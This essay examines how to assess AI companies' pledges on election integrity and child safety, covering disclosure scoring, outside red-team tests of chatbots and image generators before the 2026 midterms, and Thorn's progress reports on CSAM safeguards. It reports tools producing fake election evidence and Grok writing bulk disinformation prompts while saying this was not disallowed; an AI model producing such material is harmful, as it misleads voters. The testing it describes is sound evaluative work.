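The main objection to scoring companies on their disclosures is that a company may do the work and not write about it. The objection has some force here, because 65.5% of the "not met" marks in the Brennan Center's ratings of individual reports show only that a company sent no report on that occasion. The other 34.5% went to companies that sent a report but left a commitment out.

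The wording of the lowest rating makes this worse. The scoring sheets label it "Commitment not met", which a hurried reader will take as a finding that the company broke its pledge. The Brennan Center's appendix calls the same rating "Commitment not met or no information provided", and its brief calls it "failure to report/no progress".

OpenAI's results show that a company can be marked down for work it did but didn't report. OpenAI twice got "not met" on assessing its models, for its letter to Warner and for its website update, because neither mentioned any testing. It got "met" in January 2025 for describing its outside red teaming. But OpenAI's reply showed that some of this work was old. The company had already announced in May 2024 that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the risks of its GPT-4o model, so that work was finished and public before the September website update,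 which left it out.

Microsoft never corrected the same omission. None of its three reports covered assessing models, so it finished with "not met" on that commitment. Wang and colleagues searched Microsoft's public documents instead of relying on its letters, and gave it the point for internal red teaming. Their indicator covers red teaming in general, so the point does not prove that Microsoft tested its models for election risks, and "unknown" would be a more accurate mark than "not met".

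The usual reply to the objection is that the signatories had promised to be open. The Brennan Center points out that many did not report their progress. A company that publicly promised transparency and then kept quiet cannot fairly complain that outsiders underrate it.

This is a good reply, but it applies only to transparency, one of the eight commitments. A company that published nothing broke that commitment, but we don't know whether it kept the other seven. NetApp and Zefr, which never sent a report, account for 16 of the 62 final "not met" ratings. A fairer scheme would give each of them at most one "not met", for transparency, and mark the other seven "unknown".

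"At most" is necessary because the signatories had promised to be transparent with the public, not to answer a senator or a think tank. A company could have ignored all three requests and still kept its word by publishing a policy and an account of its actions on its website. The Brennan Center would have missed these because it looked only at what companies sent and the pages they linked to. Somebody has to check what a silent company published on its website in 2024 before an assessor marks it as having broken the transparency commitment.

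The reply is even weaker for the White House commitments because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight promised public reporting. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose its methods may not have broken any commitment. Wang and colleagues defend their scoring on other grounds, arguing that the pledges were public and prominent and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Those are good reasons to ask for disclosure, but they don't make a score of zero evidence that a company did nothing.

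Still, when a large company with a press office passes up every chance to describe its efforts, the most likely explanation is that it had little to describe. The companies had strong reasons to advertise any good work, and answering an email takes a large firm almost no effort. The inference is less safe for a small company, since a high score takes staff time. OpenAI's reply ran to many pages and came from its head of US external affairs, while the AI company Nota sent a brief note to the accord's website and received seven "not met" ratings.

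### Claims that nobody checked

Trackers can also err in a company's favour. The Brennan Center assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims as true, without checking them against outside information. It was open about this and labelled its top rating "commitment met per self-report", but people quoting the result can easily leave out "per self-report".

The Brennan Center rated X as having "met" its commitment to deal appropriately with deceptive content because X's letter described rules against misleading synthetic media and election interference. CyberScoop reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had shared a video that used AI to imitate the voice of Vice President Kamala Harris, then a candidate for president. Musk later acknowledged that the video was altered and called it a parody. The Brennan Center's method could not take this post into account, although it was public evidence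 about the same commitment. One post does not prove that X generally ignored its rules.

A letter can also describe a real measure that does little good. Many companies earned their technology ratings with provenance tools such as C2PA metadata and watermarks. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told CyberScoop that this emphasis was "disappointing" because watermarks are easy to remove. He added that companies could generally recognise content from their own models but had far more trouble with content from anyone else's. Companies deserve credit for having these tools, but the ratings do not measure whether the tools work against someone who wants to deceive voters.

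Warner saw "promising avenues" in the letters but was dissatisfied that few of the companies had offered users a clear way to report impersonation and get it remedied. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told CyberScoop that he had looked through the letters for "a number, any number" showing how much the companies' efforts had affected the threat, but found none.

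The companies did supply numbers later, but these prove little. Microsoft told the Brennan Center that its US public-awareness campaign had made more than 30 million impressions and sent more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 impressions. Only the visits reflect something voters did, since impressions measure how much advertising Microsoft placed. TikTok reported that, of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies, it took down over 97% before any user reported them. Most of those videos may have had nothing to do with AI, and the percentage leaves out deceptive videos that nobody caught.

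OpenAI gave the most useful figures. In the month before the election, about a million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT also refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, over the same period. This is evidence that the safeguard existed and that people often triggered it. But OpenAI did not report how many such requests succeeded, so readers can't tell whether the safeguard stopped nearly all of them or only half. OpenAI could have estimated that number from its own records, and outsiders can investigate by making the requests themselves, as testers did before the 2026 midterms.

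## Testing election safeguards before the 2026 midterms

Throughout 2026, outsiders tested whether AI products would mislead American voters before the midterm elections of 3 November. A failed test shows that a safeguard did not work, but the company broke a promise only if it had pledged to provide that safeguard, and the pledges for 2026 differed widely.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each published their own plans. When Bernard compared them in June, Google's was an elections page that predated its September statement. He found nothing new from Microsoft and no clear election policies at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

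The easiest promises to check concern practical questions about voting. OpenAI arranged to get information on registration and voting from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and election results from the Associated Press. Anthropic promised banners in Claude linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Anyone can ask Claude how to register to vote and see whether the banner appears.

OpenAI said it adds both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks to AI-made media, and it released a public tool that checks images for them. Google applies SynthID across its generative products, and its chatbot, Gemini, is supposed to recognise the watermark in files that users upload. Anthropic has no image, video or audio generator, so it had little to promise about AI-made media. Meta wrote about labelling AI content in advertisements and ordinary posts but, as Bernard noted, gave no information about safeguards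 in Meta AI, its own chatbot and image generator. Google's page likewise covered deception in search, advertising and YouTube, but not what would stop Gemini from making a deceptive picture.

These gaps limit what a test can prove. If Meta AI produced a fake picture of ballot fraud, that would be a safety failure, but it would not violate anything in Meta's 2026 statement.

OpenAI has the opposite problem, because two of its rules overlap. Its election statement prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, which suggests that smaller campaign uses are acceptable. Its usage policy bans political campaigning altogether. A candidate who drafts one speech with ChatGPT breaks the policy but probably not the statement. An assessor should quote both rules and say which one they are testing.

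### Warner's requests and the lapsed accord

In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies. About half of them, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, had never signed the elections accord. His letter lists six measures for companies that make AI or editing tools and ten for platforms. Warner asked the toolmakers to attach provenance data and "prominent visible watermarks" to everything their products create, to require the same of companies that resell their models, and to share detection methods with platforms and trustworthy news organisations. He asked platforms to screen uploads for these signals, to consider rules requiring visible labels, and to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules.

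Warner's letter made requests, so a company that ignored it broke no promise. The requests are still useful for judging the companies' own statements because they are more specific than most of what the companies wrote. OpenAI, for instance, met part of the request on sharing by offering to help social media companies use its provenance signals.

The elections accord, which ran only through 2024, appears to have lapsed. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections work. Norden said that, as far as he could tell, the accord's website was gone and nobody had recently reported on the companies' progress. He thought a changed political climate had let many of them "off the hook".

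A company that weakened a safeguard in 2026 therefore did not break the accord. Some of the fakes testers requested might have fallen outside the accord's scope anyway. For example, a picture of an anonymous man stuffing a ballot box neither imitates a candidate or official nor misinforms people about how to vote.

### How chatbots answered election falsehoods

The Brennan Center ran its tests between February and August 2026 and published the results in August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Ahmed (2026), one of its researchers, describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* how the testers used the profiles and posts of election deniers to write questions for six chatbots. The questions contained familiar falsehoods about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected these claims, even when the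 testers pressed them.

This surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to agree with their users. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion before presenting the facts, an approach Norden thinks is more persuasive than a blunt correction.

The details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, a third had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Claude, for example, correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down. The removals partly excuse the broken links, but voters still can't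 use them to check the answers.

A separate study by Forum AI found a similar error rate. Nearly 36% of the election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also found that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but this figure is harder to use because it combines plain mistakes with judgements about bias, on which reasonable scorers will disagree.

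Neither study directly tests the promise to send voters to reliable information. The test designed for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, comes closer. It has 15 ordinary questions per state about the time, place and manner of voting, and five adversarial ones about disputed claims. With ten states and two languages, English and Spanish, that makes 400 prompts for each of six chatbots. The design allows separate error rates for each company, state and language, and a company can't dismiss the results as a handful of bad examples.

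Companies also object to how outsiders access their products. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used the connection meant for software developers when it tested chatbots on other kinds of misinformation. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The objection about access is fair if the promise concerns the consumer product, and ISD avoided it by testing each company's default consumer model. Google's retest is weaker evidence because the company ran it only after Full Fact had contacted it.

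Microsoft's response to another test shows why assessors should withhold some test questions from companies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but some AI summaries in search engines failed. NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, and those queries no longer produce an AI summary. Microsoft may have fixed the general problem or only switched off summaries for those queries, and assessors could find out which by asking new questions on the same themes.

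Old falsehoods are also an easy test, because fact-checkers have already published answers to them. Norden was not very worried about this, arguing that new election conspiracy theories mostly reuse old themes. But on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. This is a single case, but it suggests that the Brennan Center's good result may not extend to new lies about a named candidate.

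### Generating fake evidence

The Brennan Center also asked AI tools for images, video and audio that would support the falsehoods, and every tool it tested produced something convincing. The results included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Norden said the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and the names of real officials, which made the fakes more believable.

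The testers also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for making such material, to see whether someone could produce it in bulk. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, stating in one reply that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". If that is accurate, the replies didn't break xAI's rules. Because xAI has no clear election policy, an assessor can criticise the company only for lacking one.

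These results show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. Norden said that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which is too vague to compare between companies or over time. An earlier study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, did report a rate. Researchers tested four popular image tools with 40 prompts before the 2024 election, and the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Because that figure is a share of attempts and Norden's statement is about the number of tools that failed, comparing them can't show whether safeguards have weakened since then.

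Some responses are also hard to score as a pass or a fail. When the testers asked Runway, a video and image generator, to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it generated the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. For cases like this, an assessor should add a category for partial compliance and publish examples of it.

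In October the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported that only OpenAI had made real improvements. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that convincing fakes had become easier to create with two of the generators and that the others had changed little.

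| Image generator | Earlier tests, 2026 | Retest, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made only cartoon-style pictures |
| Gemini (Google) | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
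| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates this. Two of the six generators became more permissive or less careful, and one became much safer. The evidence on Meta AI is also thin, because image generators can respond differently to the same request. A refusal in April and a fake in October could reflect a weaker safeguard or chance, and only repeated attempts on both dates could show which.

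The change in ChatGPT looks more reliable because Ahmed describes it as consistent. It also removed a discrepancy between versions. In the first round, the slower version was stricter than the faster one about a fake Homeland Security memo. By October, the slower version refused the request and the faster one drew a cartoon.

It is unclear why OpenAI improved. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its August findings, and OpenAI may have acted on those findings or may have already planned the change. The October round reused the earlier prompts, so the improvement may not extend to other prompts. A retest should repeat the old prompts for comparison and add new ones that the company has never seen.

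Google's change departs more clearly from what Warner had requested. He wanted visible watermarks as well as metadata, and Gemini added visible watermarks in the spring but had stopped by the October retest. Google apparently didn't break its own promise, because its published plans, as Bernard described them, relied on the invisible SynthID watermark, which was still present.

The Brennan Center mostly requested invented events and documents. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, tested pictures of real people by asking six generators to place fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Companies' restrictions on such pictures also vary, and the Columbia Journalism Review's report on the test described them as a "patchwork". A company can therefore do well on one kind of fake and badly on another.

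### Following an image from the generator to the feed

When generators do make convincing fakes, people mostly can't recognise them by eye. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. People therefore have to rely mostly on labels, which can fail at four points between the generator and the viewer.

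**The generator may not attach any data.** A company may label images made in its own app while a business that has licensed its model sells the same capability without labels. Warner's request about licence terms sought to address this gap, and the law now covers part of it. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that rules on embedded data took effect in both places at the start of August 2026. Since then, a signal in a new image may show only that the company obeys the law. To judge a voluntary promise, an assessor needs images made before August, or signals that go beyond the legal minimum.

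OpenAI warns in the guidance for its checking tool that someone can strip the signals from an image, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. It also doesn't prove that the company failed to attach one, unless the assessor generated the picture and inspected the original file.

**Chatbots may not read an image's metadata.** The Brennan Center gave fake media back to chatbots and asked whether it was authentic. Norden called their performance "uniformly bad". They often labeled AI images as real, including images they had made themselves, and sometimes invented a photographer or an event to explain them. The center tested them again after the California law took effect. Only Gemini checked the metadata, and its answers improved. They also became more cautious, telling users what the metadata showed and advising them to consult other sources. Two months later, *Chatbots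 Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels.

The law partly explains this. It requires companies to embed the data and offer a free detection tool, but Norden pointed out that one company's tool need not be able to read another's signal, so ChatGPT may be unable to recognise a watermark from Gemini. The law does not explain why a chatbot would fail to recognise its own company's images. Google's Gemini was supposed to identify SynthID in uploaded files. If the early failures included Gemini's own pictures, as Norden's account suggests, the feature did not work as described until August, which would be the nearest thing to a broken promise in the Brennan Center's results.

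Meta planned to use C2PA and other industry signals to label the AI material it detects. The promise covers only what Meta detects, so an unlabelled fake might mean that the signal had been lost, that Meta's software missed it, or that Meta found it and didn't display a label. Outsiders have little information to tell which happened. According to EconoTimes, an ISD review of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok found that the companies disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them, and that researchers have little or no access to these systems.

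An outsider can still narrow down where a label failed by testing a harmless picture, such as a landscape. The assessor makes the picture with a generator whose developer promises provenance data, confirms that the file contains it, posts the picture on a platform and notes whether a label appears. The assessor then downloads the posted copy and inspects it. If the data is missing, the platform removed it, possibly after reading it. If the data is intact but the post has no label, the platform either didn't read the data or didn't act on it, and only its internal records can show which. The test should cover several generators on each platform, since a platform might read C2PA metadata but ignore SynthID watermarks.

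### Campaign advertisements and counts of false claims

Political campaigns also made AI media in 2026. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. Senator Mark Warner's office cited the videos when it published his letter.

A campaign that hides its use of AI does not thereby put a technology company in breach of its pledge. The campaign may have used a tool from a company that made no pledge, or a model it runs on its own computers. Some uses are also harmless, such as a generated background in place of stock footage, and no company promised to prevent those.

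To show that an advertisement broke a promise, an assessor needs to know whose tool made it or whose platform carried it, and what that company had promised. If an undisclosed AI advertisement ran on Facebook, the assessor must check whether Meta's rules required a label and whether Meta applied them. If provenance data shows that the video came from OpenAI's tools, the assessor must check whether it was deceptive or part of the scaled campaigning that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI's decision not to accept political advertisements is simpler to test, because a single one in ChatGPT would violate it.

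NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October. X accounted for 57% of the confirmed instances, and NewsGuard traced 17 of the claims to posts there. The count is good evidence that X had a serious problem with false election claims, but weak evidence about how X handled AI because, as EconoTimes noted, it does not establish that all the claims were AI-generated.

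### Influence operations that companies caught

The companies also promised to look for organised abuse, and there is some evidence of success. In early October OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the articles. OpenAI has a team that investigates such operations and regularly publishes reports on those it disrupts.

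OpenAI did not catch this operation early. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the articles read as authentic "to the point where it was being published by legitimate outlets". ChatGPT had therefore written usable propaganda before the investigators intervened. The safeguard limited the damage, but OpenAI's report can't show how many similar operations the company missed.

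The number of reported operations is also a poor way to compare companies. Bernard found that Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that had used Google's generative AI. This could mean that nobody had misused Gemini in this way, that Google had not noticed, or that it had chosen not to publish what it found. A company that searches harder will usually find more abuse, and penalizing it for a higher count would give companies a reason to stop looking.

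## Reading company reports on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

United States federal law forbids making child sexual abuse material, even to check a safeguard, so testers there can't ask an image generator for it and publish the result as they can with fake pictures of ballot fraud. Assessors therefore depend much more on what companies report about themselves. For the Safety by Design principles, most of that reporting has gone through Thorn, the nonprofit that launched the principles with All Tech Is Human.

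### Nine promises in three stages

Thorn groups the promises by the stages of a model's life, with three sub-principles in each. When developing a model, a company promises to:

1. keep CSAM out of the training data, and address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content;
2. stress-test the model for its ability to produce abuse material;
3. build provenance or detection tools with hostile users in mind.

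When deploying it, the company promises to:

4. combat abusive content throughout its products, and let users report it;
5. assess its own models before hosting them, and minimise its hosting of other developers' models that can make CSAM;
6. try to publish a child-safety section in each model's documentation.

To maintain safety afterwards, it promises to:

7. remove models built to make CSAM, and services that "nudify" pictures of children, from its platforms and search results;
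8. invest in research and keep its safeguards effective;
9. detect and remove abuse material on its platforms.

Most of these promises also cover child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), a wider category that includes grooming messages, requests for CSAM and pictures that sexualise a child without nudity.

### How the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is hash matching. Software reduces an image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that trained reviewers have confirmed as CSAM. Platforms generally use a type of hash that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image. OpenAI, for example, uses hash matching to check for material flagged by its own child safety team or held in Thorn's library. Matches are very reliable, but the method can't recognise images that haven't been listed, including newly generated ones.

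To detect new material, companies use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate whether a file or prompt is abusive. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) defines the two figures an assessor needs to judge a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that the classifier flags.

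Companies rarely publish either. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), gives only an accuracy of 75% to 80% for the detectors that Civitai, a site that hosts image models, built to scan generated images. Accuracy is a poor measure when abuse is rare. If 10 of 10,000 images are abusive, a detector that correctly classifies 80% of the abusive images and 80% of the harmless ones finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1,998 harmless images. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate despite missing all ten. Civitai sends flagged images to human reviewers, who can correct the false alarms but not the misses.

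Even after developers remove all CSAM from its training data, an image model may be able to produce CSAM by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Developers can reduce this risk by removing one of the two from the training data. Mistral AI, a French developer, told Portnoff and Simpson that it uses classifiers to remove all nudity from its image data. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, uses software to separate sexual content from depictions of children. It said that its sexual-content detector was about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate.

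Red teaming shows whether these precautions worked, as far as the law allows such testing. If testers can get a model to write grooming messages or sexualise a child, its developer can retrain it or add a filter.

Provenance data has a different purpose here than in elections. It can help police, who search abuse images for clues to a child in danger, avoid spending time on synthetic images of children who do not exist. Metadata alone is not enough because it is easy to remove.

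None of these filters works on a model running on an offender's own computer. People download free image models and adapt them, sometimes by training them further on CSAM, so the sites that host models are an important place to intervene. Thorn keeps a list of hashes of model files that it has verified as optimised for making CSAM, and sites can use the list to block uploads. Civitai also uses "semi-permeable membranes", small add-ons that suppress a chosen concept in an image model. Portnoff and Simpson report that Civitai had added them to the models it runs on its own servers but not yet to all the models that people can download.

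### How Thorn gathered the evidence

Thorn published the annual report in October 2025, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Each of the eleven signatories could link to an existing report of its own, answer Thorn's survey, or do both. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links, Anthropic and Google did both, and the other six answered only the survey.

Companies that answered could also choose whether Thorn published an analysis of the difference between their promises and their actions, under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". Thorn published a complete analysis for Civitai, Metaphysic and the image-generation software provider Invoke, a partial one for Mistral, and none for the other seven signatories.

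Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn has "not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the information. Even the gap analyses compare a company's promises with what it says about itself, so they can find only the gaps that appear in the company's answers.

### The gaps that four companies disclosed

The table includes every gap listed in the annual report. "None" means Thorn saw no gap in the company's account, sometimes because the promise did not apply. For example, Civitai and Invoke do not develop their own models, so they have no training data to clean.

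| Sub-principle | Civitai | Invoke | Metaphysic | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | None | None | None | No analysis |
| 2. Stress-testing | None | None | No consistent red teaming | None |
| 3. Provenance | System not assessed and improved against misuse | Same | Same | Same |
| 4. Safe products | None | Paid service: no detection of abusive uploads; none of abusive output. Free version: no way to report models; no deterrence of abusive prompts | None | Cloud service: no detection of abusive output. Open models: no deterrence |
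| 5. Hosting | No tests of new models; no tests of models already hosted; no fixes for some models known to be capable of making CSAM | None | No tests for abuse capabilities before hosting | Some older models not assessed; image supplier's safeguards not confirmed |
| 6. Documentation | No child-safety section | None | None | No child-safety section |
| 7. Harmful tools | No consistent removal of nudifying tools | None | None | No analysis |
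| 8. Research | None | None | None | None |
| 9. Platforms | No matching against outside lists of known CSAM; no warnings in site search | No detection of CSAM in training data that users upload | None | No measures against misuse of agents, of code generation, or of fine-tuning |
| Total gaps | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

All four companies have the provenance gap. Civitai and Invoke attached metadata to every image, Metaphysic used C2PA, and Mistral relied on the C2PA data of its image supplier, Black Forest Labs. Each could truthfully report that it had a provenance system, but metadata that an offender can delete does not meet the sub-principle's standard of a system designed "with adversarial misuse in mind".

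Metaphysic clearly failed to do the red teaming it promised. The company told Portnoff and Simpson that it had put data curation first and that its data governance made red teaming less urgent. This explanation has some merit, since only its employees can use its models and its moderators review everything the models produce. But the sub-principle requires consistent testing and makes no exception for models with few users. Metaphysic had run two "dry-runs" and said it would begin proper testing in early 2025. The annual report covers that period but still describes the testing as a plan.

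Civitai's gaps probably matter most, because its site gives the public so many models to download. It did not test other people's models before hosting them, and relied heavily on users to report the bad ones. It still offered unmodified versions of an older image model that researchers had confirmed could make CSAM. Portnoff and Simpson note that, as of November 2024, this was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child abuse. Civitai said it lacked the hardware to test every upload. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) recorded Civitai's hope of having a trial system "later this year". Civitai gave the same answer in January 2025, and the annual report repeats it.

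The totals at the foot of the table would make an unfair ranking. Mistral has the most gaps, but it was also the only one of the eight larger signatories that let Thorn publish an analysis. Ranking companies by the totals would put Mistral at a disadvantage for being open and favor Amazon, which sent a link and has no gaps.

### Reading the answers that have no gap list

An assessor can do some of the missing analysis by comparing the other companies' answers with the wording of each promise. A year after signing, Anthropic told Portnoff and Simpson that it was still "in the process of adopting" measures to keep CSAM out of its training data, and was working to set up hash matching to do so. This falls short of the promise, although the shortfall is less dangerous than it would be at a company whose models generate images.

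OpenAI makes image and video generators, but its only sentence on training data says that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data. It does not mention separating depictions of children from adult sexual content. On documentation, OpenAI wrote only that it works closely with its product team. Google and Meta described their model cards and developer guides at more length but did not mention a child-safety section either. The right mark for these gaps is "unknown", as it is for the gaps in companies' elections reports.

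Meta says it filters its training datasets for CSAM unless people have reviewed all the material or it comes from a platform that Meta believes already screens for CSAM. Meta judges this partly by whether the platform publicly says it does. Meta's report therefore depends partly on other companies' claims about themselves, and nobody has verified Meta's report or those claims.

### What the figures can show

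Anthropic reported that it detected 859 instances of CSAM in user submissions and sent 859 reports to NCMEC. The equal numbers show that Anthropic met its legal duty to report the material it found, though searching for it was voluntary. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic had a working detection system, but it shows little about AI-generated material. Claude could not produce images, and Anthropic told Portnoff and Simpson that it was still adding tools to detect new CSAM, so most of the 859 were presumably files already on a list of known CSAM.

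Google's main testing figure has a different weakness. The company developed more than 19,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and in 2024 it evaluated more than 700,000 responses from its models. This is a serious programme, but Google did not say how many of the responses were harmful, or whether the share fell after it made changes. The published figure would be the same whether one response in a thousand was harmful (about 700) or one in ten (about 70,000).

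A figure of 100% can be even less informative. Anthropic reported stress-testing all of its models for CSAM and CSEM but did not say how many prompts counted as a test or what result would have delayed a release. Mistral reported that it had "audited and updated" 100% of its datasets for both kinds of material. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to Mistral's filter for adult content, and that such filters can miss CSAM because it often has low production values and is made in ways that conceal the location. A filter for nudity will also miss sexualised pictures of clothed children. Mistral may well have run every dataset through its filter, but the filter could still have missed abuse material.

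Reports of zero cases need the same care. Mistral reported no CSAM in users' uploads. It had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and relied on its own classifiers, whose performance it declined to disclose. Google used hash matching and found more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM in uploads to its generative AI products in 2024. Mistral's zero could be correct, since it has far fewer users, or its classifiers could have missed material that a hash list would have caught.

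Companies also use the same label for different things. Invoke told Portnoff and Simpson that it had sent NCMEC 3,302 reports of AI-generated CSAM, while Civitai reported 191 from its image generators. Civitai's 191 were pictures that a reviewer had confirmed. Invoke was evidently reporting attempts, because it had no system for examining the pictures its service produced, and it had exactly as many reports as abusive prompts. Although Invoke filed 17 times as many reports, Civitai counted 338,292 abusive prompts, about a hundred times as many as Invoke.

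Civitai's figure for warnings shown to users looks calculated rather than counted. The company reported 1,691,460 warnings, exactly five times its number of abusive prompts. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) had given 1,262,555 warnings and 252,511 prompts, also a ratio of exactly five. Civitai explained that warnings outnumber prompts because it shows them earlier in its process, but user behavior is unlikely to produce exactly the same ratio twice. Perhaps its system flags a prompt only after a fifth warning, or perhaps someone multiplied the number of prompts by five. Either way, the warnings are not evidence independent of the prompt count.

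### Why a count goes up

Civitai and Invoke reported often enough for an assessor to follow their numbers over time. Each company's totals are cumulative from the date it joined, so the increases between reports are more useful than the totals. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) gives Civitai's October 2024 figure, and Thorn's page of summaries gives Invoke's.

| Report covering the period to | Civitai: total abusive prompts | Civitai: added since last report | Invoke: total abusive prompts | Invoke: added since last report |
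|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 120,000 | – | 73 | – |
| January 2025 | 252,511 | Up to about 132,500 | 2,822 | 2,749 |
| April 2025 | 338,292 | 85,781 | 3,302 | 480 |

Both companies' totals rose throughout, but each company added fewer prompts in the last period than in the one before. Invoke pointed out its own drop, which anyone who saw only the totals in the annual report would have missed.

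Invoke's jump from 73 to 2,822 shows why such counts are hard to interpret. Between those two reports, Invoke replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own, which it said errs on the side of false alarms. The count may have risen because more people tried to make abuse material that winter, because the new tool caught attempts that the old one missed, or because it flagged more innocent prompts. Invoke ran the two tools in parallel before switching, so it could probably say which, but it has not published the comparison.

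A falling count is also hard to interpret. Warnings and bans may have deterred offenders, but offenders may also have learned to word their prompts more carefully or moved to the free version of Invoke's software, from which the company collects no data.

Counts of abusive prompts are easier to interpret alongside the total number of requests a company handled. In January 2025 Civitai reported that abusive prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. The annual report gives no such percentage, so readers cannot tell whether the later slowdown reflects fewer attempts per user or fewer users. Definitions can also change between reports. In October 2024 Civitai said it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM, but by April 2025 its reported total since joining had fallen to 380. Civitai had revised its tracking system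 in between, which probably explains the drop.

Counts from outside the companies have some of the same problems. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is worrying, and a real increase is the most likely explanation because the images have become much easier to make, but a hotline that searches harder will also find more. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), from November, still put AI-generated material at a small share of all CSAM. An assessor can't determine from either finding whether any particular signatory kept its promises.

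### Thorn's conclusions and its interests

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a blog post on lessons from the first year, warned that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, and that too few companies deal with the way models combine innocent pictures of children with adult material. Metadata is too easy to strip, and almost no openly released models come with provenance tools. Hosting sites and search engines do not consistently test models or remove abusive tools. Thorn also wanted more independent evaluation and more precise reports to the hotlines about whether material was AI-generated.

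These criticisms are more candid than anything the companies wrote, but the post does not link them to specific companies. This matters when reading the table of gaps. Thorn wrote that it was "not yet seeing meaningful mitigations" against the misuse of AI agents and code-writing tools, which suggests a failing across the industry, but the annual report lists that failing only for Mistral.

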